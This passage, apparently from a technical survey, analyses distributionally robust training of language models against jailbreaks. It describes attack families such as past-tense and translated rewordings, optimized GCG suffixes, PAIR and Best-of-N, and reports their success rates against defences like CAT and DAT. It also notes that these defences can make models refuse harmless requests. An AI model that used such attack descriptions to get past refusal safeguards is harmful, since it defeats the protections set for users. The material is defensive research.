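A small change in an image's pixel values usually leaves its content unchanged, but text has no equally natural distance. The table compares three ways of measuring how far an adversary has moved the request "How do I forge a passport?", treating each word as one token. The last row is a harmless request.

| New prompt | Word edits | Movement of token embeddings | Difference in meaning |
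|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense: "How did people forge a passport?" | 2 | Large for two tokens | Small |
| French: "Comment falsifier un passeport ?" | 6 | Undefined, because the lengths differ | Small, if the measure works across languages |
| The request plus 20 meaningless words | 20 | Undefined, because the lengths differ | None for a reader who ignores the suffix |
| Harmless: "How do I renew a passport?" | 1 | Large for one token | Small in topic, large in intent |

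Edit distance puts the harmless request closer than any of the three jailbreaks. It also fails to place a translation near the original. Any request of up to six words is at most six edits from the original, so the French version, which shares no word with it, is as far away as an unrelated question. A ball large enough for the adversary to translate every request would also let it replace every request with any other of the same length. Edit distance works better for suffixes, where a designer can forbid every change except additions at the end. Erase-and-check, the token-deleting defence described earlier, certifies against this kind of change.

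The embedding distance in CAT has a different problem, which is that the ball may contain no prompt except the one at its centre. CAT lets each token's vector move by 5 to 10% of the average size of an embedding. Suppose two words have embeddings of average size and a cosine similarity of 0.9, so they point in nearly the same direction. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 1.8}$, or about 45% of the average size. This is 4.5 to 9 times the limit, so even swapping one word for a closely related one may move the prompt outside the ball.

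Real jailbreaks are too distant to be in CAT's ambiguity set, so CAT's robustness to them must carry over from training on nearby vectors. We can't use the DRO guarantee to predict when this will happen.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues explain the failures of this kind of training by distinguishing two types of prompt. Model-specific prompts, such as optimized suffixes, exploit quirks of one model and rarely work on others. Data-specific prompts, such as requests in the past tense, are natural text that tends to work on many models. Searching near each training prompt helps mainly against model-specific prompts. In their experiments, they set the perturbation limit to infinity and restrict only the number of search steps, which avoids choosing a radius but leaves no defined ball to certify.

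A distance based on meaning looks more promising. A designer could run each prompt through a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into one vector, and compare the vectors. The past-tense and French versions should then be near the original. But an encoder may place the version with a meaningless suffix far away and the harmless question "How do officials spot a forged passport?" close by. Dong warns that the transport cost in a Wasserstein version of DPO may likewise not reflect what people regard as similar.

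The ideal ground cost would be low whenever the harmful intent stays the same and infinite when it disappears. Computing it would require recognizing harmful intent in any wording, which is what refusal training is meant to teach. A developer could partly avoid this circularity by using a large, slow judge to compute the cost during training and then deploying a smaller, faster model. The guarantee would still be only as good as the judge, because a jailbreak whose harmful intent the judge missed would count as distant.

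### What a fixed budget buys

The ground cost and the radius $\varepsilon$ together limit the probability that a distribution in the ball can assign to a new attack family. If every prompt in the family is at least a distance $d$ from the data, the family's probability is at most $\varepsilon/d$. With a radius of 0.5, a family at distance 10 can have a probability of at most 5%, while the same radius allows half of all prompts to move a distance of 1.

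Under edit distance, that is enough to change "forge" to "renew" in half of the requests. The target response is still a refusal, so the model now has a high loss if it correctly answers the harmless question. If it gives the refusal a probability of $e^{-20}$ on that question, moving half of the prompts there adds about 10 to the robust risk. Translating a prompt into French takes six edits, so the adversary can translate only 8.3% of the prompts. If the refusal's loss is 2 on the French version, this adds less than 0.2. The adversary will therefore choose the harmless question, and DRO will train the model to refuse it.

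The 0-1 loss is zero when the model answers the passport-renewal question. Using this loss fixes the certificate, but a developer who trains with the SFT loss still needs a ground cost that keeps harmful prompts far from harmless ones.

These shares change if we limit something other than the average distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the square root of the average squared distance, so it penalizes long moves much more heavily. At a radius of 0.5, a family at distance 10 can hold at most 0.25% of the probability, and one at distance 1 can hold at most 25%. With $W_\infty$, both shares are zero because no prompt may move further than 0.5.

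### Results for simplified language models

Theorists have proved robustness results for a much simpler kind of model that learns in context, meaning it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains $N$ solved problems, each an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and one unsolved problem. The model must infer the hidden weights $w$ and predict the missing answer. The model has a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax that ordinary language models use to turn attention scores into positive weights. The inputs and $w$ are Gaussian.

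Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, place a $W_2$ ball of radius $\rho$ around the distribution of tasks, that is, of the weights $w$. For a task with $d$ dimensions and a model whose attention heads have dimension $m$, they bound the worst-case risk by

$$\text{ordinary risk} + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

They conclude from this that the radius a model can tolerate grows with the square root of $m$. This holds only while the middle term, which contains $m$, dominates. Since $C_2$ is one half, with 16 examples and a tolerated risk increase of 0.1, the bound permits only a radius below 0.9, however large the model is.

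The paper's key derivations were checked in Lean, a proof assistant, so the main question is whether the premises hold. The proof assumes that the loss becomes less sensitive to the task as $\sqrt{d/m}$ shrinks. But the paper's own lemma on sensitivity contains no $m$, and it describes the trained model as ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose predictions don't depend on the size of the attention heads. The paper therefore assumes the benefit of capacity rather than deriving it.

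Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of flipped labels that a model tolerated rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.59 at 3 billion. Labels in a two-way choice carry no information when half of them are wrong, so a model that tolerates more than half must be relying on what it learned in training. Neither the theorem nor this test involves rewording a harmful request while keeping the task the same, as a jailbreak does.

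*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* adds a trainable embedding matrix to the same kind of simplified model to study why perturbing embeddings helps against attacks on the input itself. It proves a bound on the error under input attacks that falls as the embedding radius grows. The DRO guarantee doesn't cover this transfer from embeddings to inputs, but the reason for the transfer is less encouraging. If the embedding matrix stays fixed and the radius grows without limit, the paper's formula implies that the trained model predicts zero for every problem, which makes it robust in the same way as a model that refuses every request.

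The bound also suggests keeping the singular values of the embedding matrix close to one another, so that the matrix stretches different directions by similar amounts. The paper adds a penalty to CAT that encourages this. On Vicuna-7B, the resulting model's answers beat those of a reference model 65.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for plain CAT, but PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. The new method also lowered the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain both changes. Varying the strength of the penalty made little difference, so the experiments don't show that singular values matter.

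Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, vary the number of perturbed examples instead of the size of each perturbation. Their attacker appends $M_{\text{test}}$ extra examples to the prompt and shifts each input by a limited distance, which imitates a suffix of that many tokens. If training used $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples, the part of their bound that depends on length is proportional to

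$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

Defending against an attack with four times as many perturbed examples therefore requires only twice as many in training. The theorem assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original prompt and that the permitted shift grows with the square root of the input's dimension. It shows how the lengths scale, but not how many tokens are enough for a real model.

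Fu and colleagues then trained five real models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens found by GCG, the gradient-based attack, and tested them on suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced ASR by at least 30% in every setting. For GCG, ASR rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The relationship was less consistent for suffix attacks not used in training. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ.

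Two other attacks tested don't use suffixes. DeepInception, which rewrites the whole prompt, succeeded on 76% of requests to the original Vicuna-7B and on none after training with 20-token suffixes. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% with 20-token training but was 55% with 50-token training. Training on longer suffixes expands the set only to prompts with longer suffixes, while PAIR rewrites the prompt itself.

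## Sets built from attack families or from a text generator

A Wasserstein ball requires a distance between prompts, and none of the usual distances puts every jailbreak close to the request it disguises. A designer can avoid choosing a distance by listing known attack families and allowing any mixture of them. The designer can also use a generative model to write new prompts that go beyond the list.

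### Known families as groups

Group DRO gives each attack family $g$ its own distribution $P_g$ and allows every mixture of the $m$ families. The average loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the families' losses, so no mixture can do more damage than the worst single family:

$$\sup_{\omega}\; \sum_{g=1}^m \omega_g\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;z)] \;=\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;z)]$$

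Here $\omega_g$ is the share of family $g$ in the mixture. The set has no radius and does not depend on each family's share of the training data. Optimized suffixes are the worst family for both models in the opening section's table, so the robust risk is 2.0 for model A and 1.0 for model B. Model B's certificate has risen from 0.242 to 1.0, but it now covers an attacker who learns of the model's weakness and sends only suffixes, and it limits that attacker's ASR to 63% for a single attempt.

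Group DRO also reverses the ranking of models C and D. Plain ASR and the KL ball favor model D, but group DRO selects model C because its worst-family ASR is 4%, compared with 100% for model D, which always complied with suffixes.

Training only on the worst family at each step could make the model lurch from one family to another. The usual algorithm instead keeps a weight for each family and raises it gradually. With step size $\eta$ and current losses $\ell_g$, the update is

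$$\omega_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\omega_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h \omega_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

and the model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g \omega_g \ell_g$. The table shows one update for model A with $\eta = 0.1$, starting from the shares in the data.

| Attack family | Loss | Weight before | $e^{0.1\,\ell_g}$ | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.10 | 90% | 1.010 | 0.9090 | 89.5% |
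| Translation | 0.50 | 9% | 1.051 | 0.0946 | 9.3% |
| Optimized suffixes | 2.00 | 1% | 1.221 | 0.0122 | 1.2% |

One update changes the weights little, but the changes compound. If the losses stayed the same, suffixes would have 6% of the weight after 10 updates and half after 25. With losses still fixed, the weights after $t$ updates are proportional to $p_g\,e^{\eta t \ell_g}$, which is the worst case under KL with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. About 11 updates give the worst mixture in the KL ball of radius 0.1. An adversary restricted to that ball could not shift more weight to suffixes, whereas group DRO keeps doing so until the model's loss on them falls to that of another family.

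The guarantee covers every mixture of the listed families but no attacks from other families. In *CHASE* (2026), a defender trained only on prompts from PAIR became much better at resisting PAIR but improved far less against attacks that work differently, such as AutoDAN.

A new mixture of attacks within a listed family can also fall outside the set. Suppose 90% of the translations in the data are into French, with a loss of 0.1, and 10% are into Zulu, with a loss of 3. The family's average loss is 0.39, but an attacker who uses only Zulu gets a loss almost eight times as high. Making Zulu a separate group would fix this, but splitting families into finer groups leaves fewer examples in each.

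### Small groups and overfitting

Small groups are a problem because a network can memorize them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on three datasets in which a surface feature usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "never" usually signal a contradiction.

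With ordinary settings, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Training loss was therefore close to zero in every group, so group DRO's reweighting had almost no effect. The failures appeared only on new examples from the rare groups. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM, ordinary settings | Group DRO, ordinary settings | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
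|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Stopping early prevents the network from fitting every example. ERM then fits the rare groups poorly because they hardly affect the average loss, while group DRO avoids this. A strong penalty on large parameters worked about as well on the two image datasets, but it had to be 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help.

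Comparing group DRO with ERM only when both stop early exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping made ERM much worse on the image datasets. Against the best version of ERM in the table, group DRO gained 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, but its average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower.

Even with regularization, the smallest group in Waterbirds had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The added term for an attack family with 50 prompts would be more than nine times as large as for one with 4,500.

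MultiNLI is the closest of the three to refusal training, since it involves fine-tuning a language model for a few passes through the data. Each of its groups combines a surface feature with a correct answer, such as "contradiction without a negation word". A developer could likewise put harmful role-play prompts in one group and harmless ones in another. Without the harmless group, a model could lower its robust risk by refusing all role-play.

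The losses of these groups would need a common scale. A good model may have an SFT loss of several hundred on a long helpful answer because there are many acceptable ways to word it. The harmless group would then always have the highest loss, and training would neglect the attacks.

### Letting shares, prompts and preferences shift separately

Group DRO assumes that the prompts within each family stay the same. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, drop this assumption for models trained with DPO. Their ambiguity set has three levels, each with its own radius:

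- **Group shares.** The mixture may differ from the training mixture by a limited total variation.
- **Prompts.** Within each group, the adversary may move prompt embeddings at a limited average cost, where the cost of a move is half the squared distance.
- **Preferences.** For each pair of answers, the adversary may swap the preferred and the rejected answer with a probability of up to $\rho$.

The adversary's choice at one level doesn't restrict its choices at the others, so the worst case can be worked out from the inside outwards, starting with preferences. Let $M = \beta\,[g(y_r) - g(y_h)]$ be the DPO margin from the opening section. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$. Swapping the two answers changes it to $\log(1+e^{M})$, which is larger by exactly $M$. The adversary therefore swaps as often as it may when $M$ is positive and never when $M$ is negative, which gives a loss of

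$$\log(1+e^{-M}) + \rho\,\max(M, 0)$$

Ordinary DPO keeps increasing $M$, but for $\rho$ between 0 and one half, this loss has its minimum at $M = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 4.6 when $\rho$ is 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching that minimum means the refusal's log-probability has gained 46 more than the harmful answer's, so a small $\rho$ would hardly weaken refusal training. It would mainly limit the damage from mislabelled pairs.

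The algorithm perturbs prompts by taking gradient steps on their embeddings, as CAT does. In theory the limit applies only to the average cost, but in practice Jian and Yang also cap the cost of each perturbation at the average budget, which removes most of the difference from ordinary adversarial training. The algorithm then updates the group weights with the multiplicative rule above and moves them back inside the permitted radius whenever they leave it.

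None of the experiments used jailbreaks or refusals. The main one used short social-media texts to train a model to prefer completions that sounded fearful over ones that sounded angry. The groups were six clusters that an algorithm found in the embeddings. The simulated shift in prompts replaced at most one word with a synonym, a far smaller change than a jailbreak makes. Other experiments swapped preference labels in the training data and ran general benchmarks.

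Under all three shifts at once, TPO raised worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 79.9% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 82.6% to 83.2% for a Llama model with 1 billion. Group reweighting contributed little. When only the group shares shifted, the case it is meant for, reweighting alone gave 76.8% on the Qwen model compared with 76.2% for DPO, and DPO was very slightly better on the Llama model. Perturbing the prompts alone raised the Qwen figure to 80.4%. These results are weak support for reweighting attack families in refusal training, though six automatically found clusters may differ from one another much less than role-play differs from translation.

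### Letting a generator supply the prompts

A text generator may write prompts that nobody has thought of, which a list of attack families can't contain. One way to use a generator is as the centre of the ambiguity set. *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2022) fits a simple family of distributions to the data and centres the set on the fitted distribution. If that distribution were a language model, it would give some probability to every string, so even a KL ball around it could include distributions that give weight to prompts absent from the data.

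Using a fitted family is meant to reduce sampling error. A Wasserstein ball centred on $n$ raw examples typically needs a radius proportional to $n^{-1/D}$ to contain the true distribution, where $D$ is the dimension of the data. With 10,000 examples and 100 dimensions, this factor is 0.91, so the data hardly reduces the radius. For a suitable fitted family, the sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, which gives a factor of 0.01 for the same number of examples.

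The drawback is a misspecification error, the distance between the true distribution and what the fitted family can express. More data doesn't reduce it, so the radius has to be large enough to cover it. Iyengar and colleagues tested the method on investment portfolios and regression. For jailbreaks, the misspecification error would include any of next year's attacks to which the language model assigns almost no probability.

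Wen and Yang go further and make the generator the adversary. Let $G_\phi$ be a generator with parameters $\phi$, and let $J(\phi)$ be its training loss on the real data, which measures how badly it reproduces them. Their generative ambiguity set contains every $G_\phi$ whose training loss stays within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\phi:\, J(\phi)\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim G_\phi}[\ell(\theta;z)]$$

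The adversary changes the generator's parameters to make its samples as damaging as possible while the generator can still reproduce the original data. A low $J$ keeps the reverse KL divergence from the data low, up to terms that don't depend on $\phi$. Unlike the adversary in an unrestricted reverse KL ball, this one can use only distributions that the generator can produce, which should rule out most gibberish.

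Training alternates between the generator and the model. To find the worst generator, the algorithm rewards it for samples on which the model has a high loss and penalizes it for its own training loss $J$. The weight on this penalty increases when $J$ exceeds the budget and decreases otherwise. The samples don't provide a usable gradient for $\phi$, so the method uses techniques from reinforcement learning. It then draws a dataset from the worst generator and trains the model on it. For prompts, this would amount to training an automated attacker while penalizing it for losing the ability to write ordinary text.

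Wen and Yang also show how a limited generator weakens the result. Suppose every possible deployment distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of one the generator can produce. The search may then underestimate the true worst case by an additional $L\,\Gamma$. Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which may be large for a language model. Measuring $\Gamma$ would also require a list of all these deployment distributions, including those made up of future jailbreaks.

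Their main experiment forecasts carbon emissions from electricity. They trained on two years of data from California and tested on 14 datasets from other years and regions. The average squared error was 0.0450 with ordinary training, 0.0288 with KL-DRO, 0.0342 with Wasserstein DRO and 0.0163 with the generative set. But adding samples from a diffusion model to the training data, with no adversary, reduced the error to 0.0271, which is about 62% of the generative set's improvement over ordinary training.

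Neither this experiment nor Wen and colleagues' workload predictions, which use the same kind of set, involved prompts. Still, the electricity result suggests that much of a generator's benefit may come from its varied samples, which a defence can use without solving for a worst case.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), from Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, does this for jailbreaks. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text and not only continue it. Given a harmful answer, the model can therefore write prompts that might plausibly have come before it. DAT then works as follows:

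1. For each harmful behaviour in the HarmBench training set, the diffusion model samples 1,000 prompts for a fixed harmful answer.
2. The developers try each prompt on the model they want to defend, and a judge scores how harmful the reply is. They keep the 16 best-scoring prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in total.
3. They run continuous adversarial training on these prompts, as in CAT.
4. In the same updates, a penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to those of the original model.

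DAT is related to DRO but is not a form of it, because it averages over the generated prompts instead of taking the worst case over a set of prompt distributions. Its only worst-case search is over embeddings. DAT mainly improves the distribution that it averages over.

Step 2 brings DAT somewhat closer to DRO, because keeping the most damaging 16 of 1,000 prompts resembles CVaR over the worst 1.6%. But DAT selects these prompts only once, against the undefended model, whereas a CVaR adversary would reselect them as the model changed.

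### The DAT theorem

Hu and colleagues justify the generator with a theorem. For a harmful answer $y$, compare the prompts that precede $y$ in natural text with the prompts that the generator writes for $y$. Suppose the total variation between these two distributions, averaged over harmful answers, is at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Then for any model,

$$\big|R_{\text{natural}}(\theta) - R_{\text{generated}}(\theta)\big| \;\le\; 2M\varepsilon$$

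where each $R$ is the average loss after the worst embedding perturbation. The proof is short. If two distributions have a total variation of $\varepsilon$, one can be turned into the other by moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability. At worst this probability moves from prompts with loss $-M$ to prompts with loss $M$, which changes the average by $2M\varepsilon$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the same argument gives a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. A model with an ASR of 10% on generated prompts would then have at most 20% on natural ones if $\varepsilon$ were 0.1.

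This is in effect a guarantee over a total-variation ball centred on the generator, so it does not identify which prompts the generator gets wrong.

The paper's main text describes the natural risk as an average over all natural text, but the proof in the appendix covers only prompts paired with harmful answers. The proof therefore gives no bound on how the model treats harmless requests. The natural risk also weights each prompt by how often it occurs in natural text, whereas attackers choose prompts because they work. Optimized suffixes almost never occur in natural text, so a model could fail on all of them with hardly any effect on the natural risk.

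Hu and colleagues assume a value for $\varepsilon$ and don't measure it. A classifier that tells natural prompts from generated ones could partly check this value. If it is 75% accurate on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between their distributions is at least 0.5. But this is only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, and the theorem requires an upper bound. The check also requires a good sample of natural prompts that led to harmful answers.

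Filtering causes a bigger problem, because the theorem applies to the generator before step 2. If a filter keeps the top 1.6% of a distribution, the total variation between the filtered and the original distribution is 0.984. Even if the diffusion model imitated natural text perfectly, the prompts used in training would have an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.98. The bound would then be $1.97M$, barely below the $2M$ limit on the difference between any two averages of such a loss. DAT also drops the cut-offs that CAT places on its loss, so the loss it trains on has no finite $M$.

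### How well DAT works

Hu and colleagues tested the defended models on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, using five attacks. Two were GCG and PAIR. The third, Best-of-N, tries 1,000 randomly scrambled copies of a request, while a direct attack samples 1,000 replies to the plain request. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion language model. An attack counts as successful if any of its attempts gets a harmful answer. The "any attack" column gives the share of behaviours for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded.

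| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Generator only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
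| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No defence | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

Over all attacks combined, DAT reduced ASR to 36% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 18% and 75%. Nearly all of this advantage comes from Inpainting, which writes prompts the same way as DAT's training generator. Inpainting was therefore an unseen attack family for CAT and MixAT but not for DAT, although the behaviours came from a different benchmark.

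Without Inpainting, DAT loses its advantage over MixAT. Adding up the other four columns for Llama-3-8B shows that those attacks together broke at most 10 of the 100 behaviours for MixAT and at most 18 for DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the limits are 7 for MixAT and 8 for DAT. In group DRO terms, DAT added a strong attack family to the list, and the model learned to resist it.

The PAIR results give some evidence of wider benefits, since neither CAT nor DAT used PAIR in training. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-14B was 14% with CAT and 0% with DAT, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of behaviours. On Llama-3-8B the rates were 13% and 8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with requests in the past tense and in other languages, but their five attacks include neither.

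The model in the "generator only" row was trained without the embedding perturbations. It resisted Inpainting even better than DAT did, but Best-of-N still succeeded 88% of the time. CAT had the opposite pattern, with success rates of 0% for Best-of-N and 88% for Inpainting. Training on fluent new prompts and training on small perturbations evidently protect against different attacks, so a model needs both.

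In a separate series on Llama-3-8B, increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 also cut the ASR of Inpainting from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence for their theorem, but the theorem has no term for the number of samples, and drawing more samples doesn't change the generator's $\varepsilon$.

Another comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from the filter. With compliance held equal, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped Inpainting for 78% of behaviours, while training on the 16 least effective stopped it for 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour stopped it for 46%. All of these prompts came from the same generator. Training on prompts that the model gets wrong, as in DRO, seems to help more than following the theorem and matching the natural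 distribution.

The comparison with CAT doesn't hold every hyperparameter fixed. The paper's appendix lists different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods on Llama-3-8B, and twice as many attack steps for DAT as for CAT on Qwen2.5-14B. These differences are unlikely to explain the fall from 88% to 32% on Inpainting, but they could explain a few percentage points in the other columns.

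DAT also makes the model refuse more. XSTest compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama-3-8B, the same level as with CAT, and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 54.4% with CAT. General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3-8B scored 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after, and Qwen2.5-14B lost less than two points.

A developer can recover some of the lost answers by strengthening the penalty in step 4 or by taking fewer attack steps. On Llama-3-8B, DAT resisted Inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance that Hu and colleagues tried. But when its compliance was close to that of the undefended model, DAT was only about as robust as the earlier methods, and Inpainting succeeds against those for at least three-quarters of behaviours.

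## Choosing the radius

The radius has to allow for both sampling error and a change in the attacks. More data reduces the first but not the second.

For a Wasserstein ball, the two allowances add up. Let $P_0$ be the distribution that produced the data, $P$ the sample of $n$ prompts, and $Q$ the deployment distribution. By the triangle inequality,

$$W(P,Q) \;\le\; W(P,P_0) + W(P_0,Q)$$

Suppose the attackers' shift has size 2 and sampling error adds $10/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts. The radius should then be 3 with 100 prompts, 2.1 with 10,000 and 2.01 with a million. With a million prompts, a radius based on sampling error alone would be 0.01, which leaves out almost the whole shift.

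Most published formulas are of that kind. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting rather than for distribution shift.

### Radii for sampling error

For f-divergence balls, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, set the radius at $\rho/n$ and take $\rho$ from the chi-squared distribution. For an upper limit with 95% confidence, $\rho$ is 2.71. With $\varepsilon = 2.71/n$, the chi-squared robust risk, $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]}$, equals the usual 95% upper confidence limit for an average, because its second term is 1.645 times $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]/n}$.

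This ball only has to contain a distribution whose average loss is at least as high as the true distribution's. It usually doesn't contain the true distribution itself, because it only reweights the listed prompts. The confidence level is exact only in the limit of a large sample. The theory also allows dependent examples, but only if the process that generates them is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time, and a new attack family violates that condition.

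With 5,000 prompts, the radius is 0.00054 for the chi-squared divergence and 0.00027 for KL. At these radii, reweighting can raise an attack family's share from 1% of the data to only about 1.2%. Even for a batch of 64 prompts, the KL formula gives a radius of 0.02, whereas WARDEN worked best with a radius near 0.1.

As a dataset grows, a fixed radius quickly becomes much larger than sampling error requires. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result for reverse KL balls in which the chance that sampling error invalidates the bound falls roughly like $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. For 5,000 prompts and a radius of 0.1, that is $e^{-500}$. Anyone who uses such a radius on a whole dataset must therefore want protection from something other than sampling error.

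The classical Wasserstein formula, which aims to put the true distribution inside the ball, has the opposite problem. Its radius shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions (for $d$ above 2), so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples. Llama-3-8B's token embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so even for one-token prompts, that multiplier has more than 1,200 digits. Going from one prompt to 5,000 reduces the radius by only 0.2%.

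Kuhn and colleagues note that nobody can improve this rate much in general. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a new draw from the same distribution is rarely close to any earlier draw. Real prompts may occupy a part of the space with far fewer dimensions, which would help, but even with 20 dimensions, halving the radius would take about a million times as much data. A radius that hardly shrinks would cover many new attacks by accident, along with many prompt distributions that will never occur.

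*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) later obtained a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ by weakening the requirement. The robust risk only has to exceed the true average loss, up to an error of order $1/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution, as long as it contains one on which the model's average loss is about as high. Gao's conditions limit how fast the loss can change with the input and how heavy the tails of the data can be.

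Unlike the classical radius, the smaller radius depends on a measure of how many different loss functions the model can produce, as Iyengar and colleagues explain. This is a drawback because that measure may be enormous for a network with billions of parameters.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, also obtain the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, and their theory permits a radius that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. A follow-up, *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), concludes that users can choose the radius freely and still expect good generalization. A developer can therefore enlarge the radius to allow for new attacks, but the theorems don't determine by how much.

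For a finished model, a developer can bound sampling error separately and reserve the whole radius for changes in the attacks. In the Wasserstein dual, the developer fixes the multiplier $\lambda$ in advance and averages the adversary's best result, $\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,c(z,z_0)\}$, over fresh examples $z_0$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does each of these values, and Hoeffding's inequality again puts the error below 0.04 for 1,000 examples.

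### What a larger radius buys when attacks change

Li and colleagues bound the excess loss on the deployment distribution, meaning the loss above the lowest that any model could achieve there. Two parts of their bound depend on the radius $r$:

$$L \cdot \big(\text{distance from } Q \text{ to the ball}\big) \;+\; \big(\text{worst-case rise in loss over the ball}\big)$$

The second part refers to the model that is best for the original distribution. As $r$ grows, the first part falls until the ball contains $Q$, while the second keeps rising, so increasing $r$ beyond that point can only worsen the bound.

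Li and colleagues recommend using the size of the shift as the radius if developers know it. They also note that reliable learning is generally impossible under an arbitrary shift about which nothing is known. Developers cannot get this information about the shift from a formula in $n$.

Research on language models has the same gap. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proves that, for a given radius and simplified models, robust training on $n$ examples approaches the solution it would find with unlimited data. The squared error in the $d$ parameters shrinks like $d/n$, but this rate covers only sampling error. The proof also assumes that every distribution in the ball has enough variety to determine the parameters, which is harder to satisfy when the ball is larger.

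Their algorithms take the radius, or an equivalent setting, as an input. In one experiment, they trained models on a reward that gave weight 0.1 to angry text and 0.9 to fearful text, then tested them at every mixture of the two. The reward stayed most consistent with the chi-squared version. But a developer preparing for new jailbreaks doesn't know both ends of the range in advance, as the experimenters did.

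### Learning from five past attack families

A developer might estimate the next shift from earlier ones. Suppose five attack families have appeared, at distances of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 8 from the data available before each one. The distance measure must stay finite when families share no prompts. A Wasserstein distance does, but all five KL divergences would be infinite.

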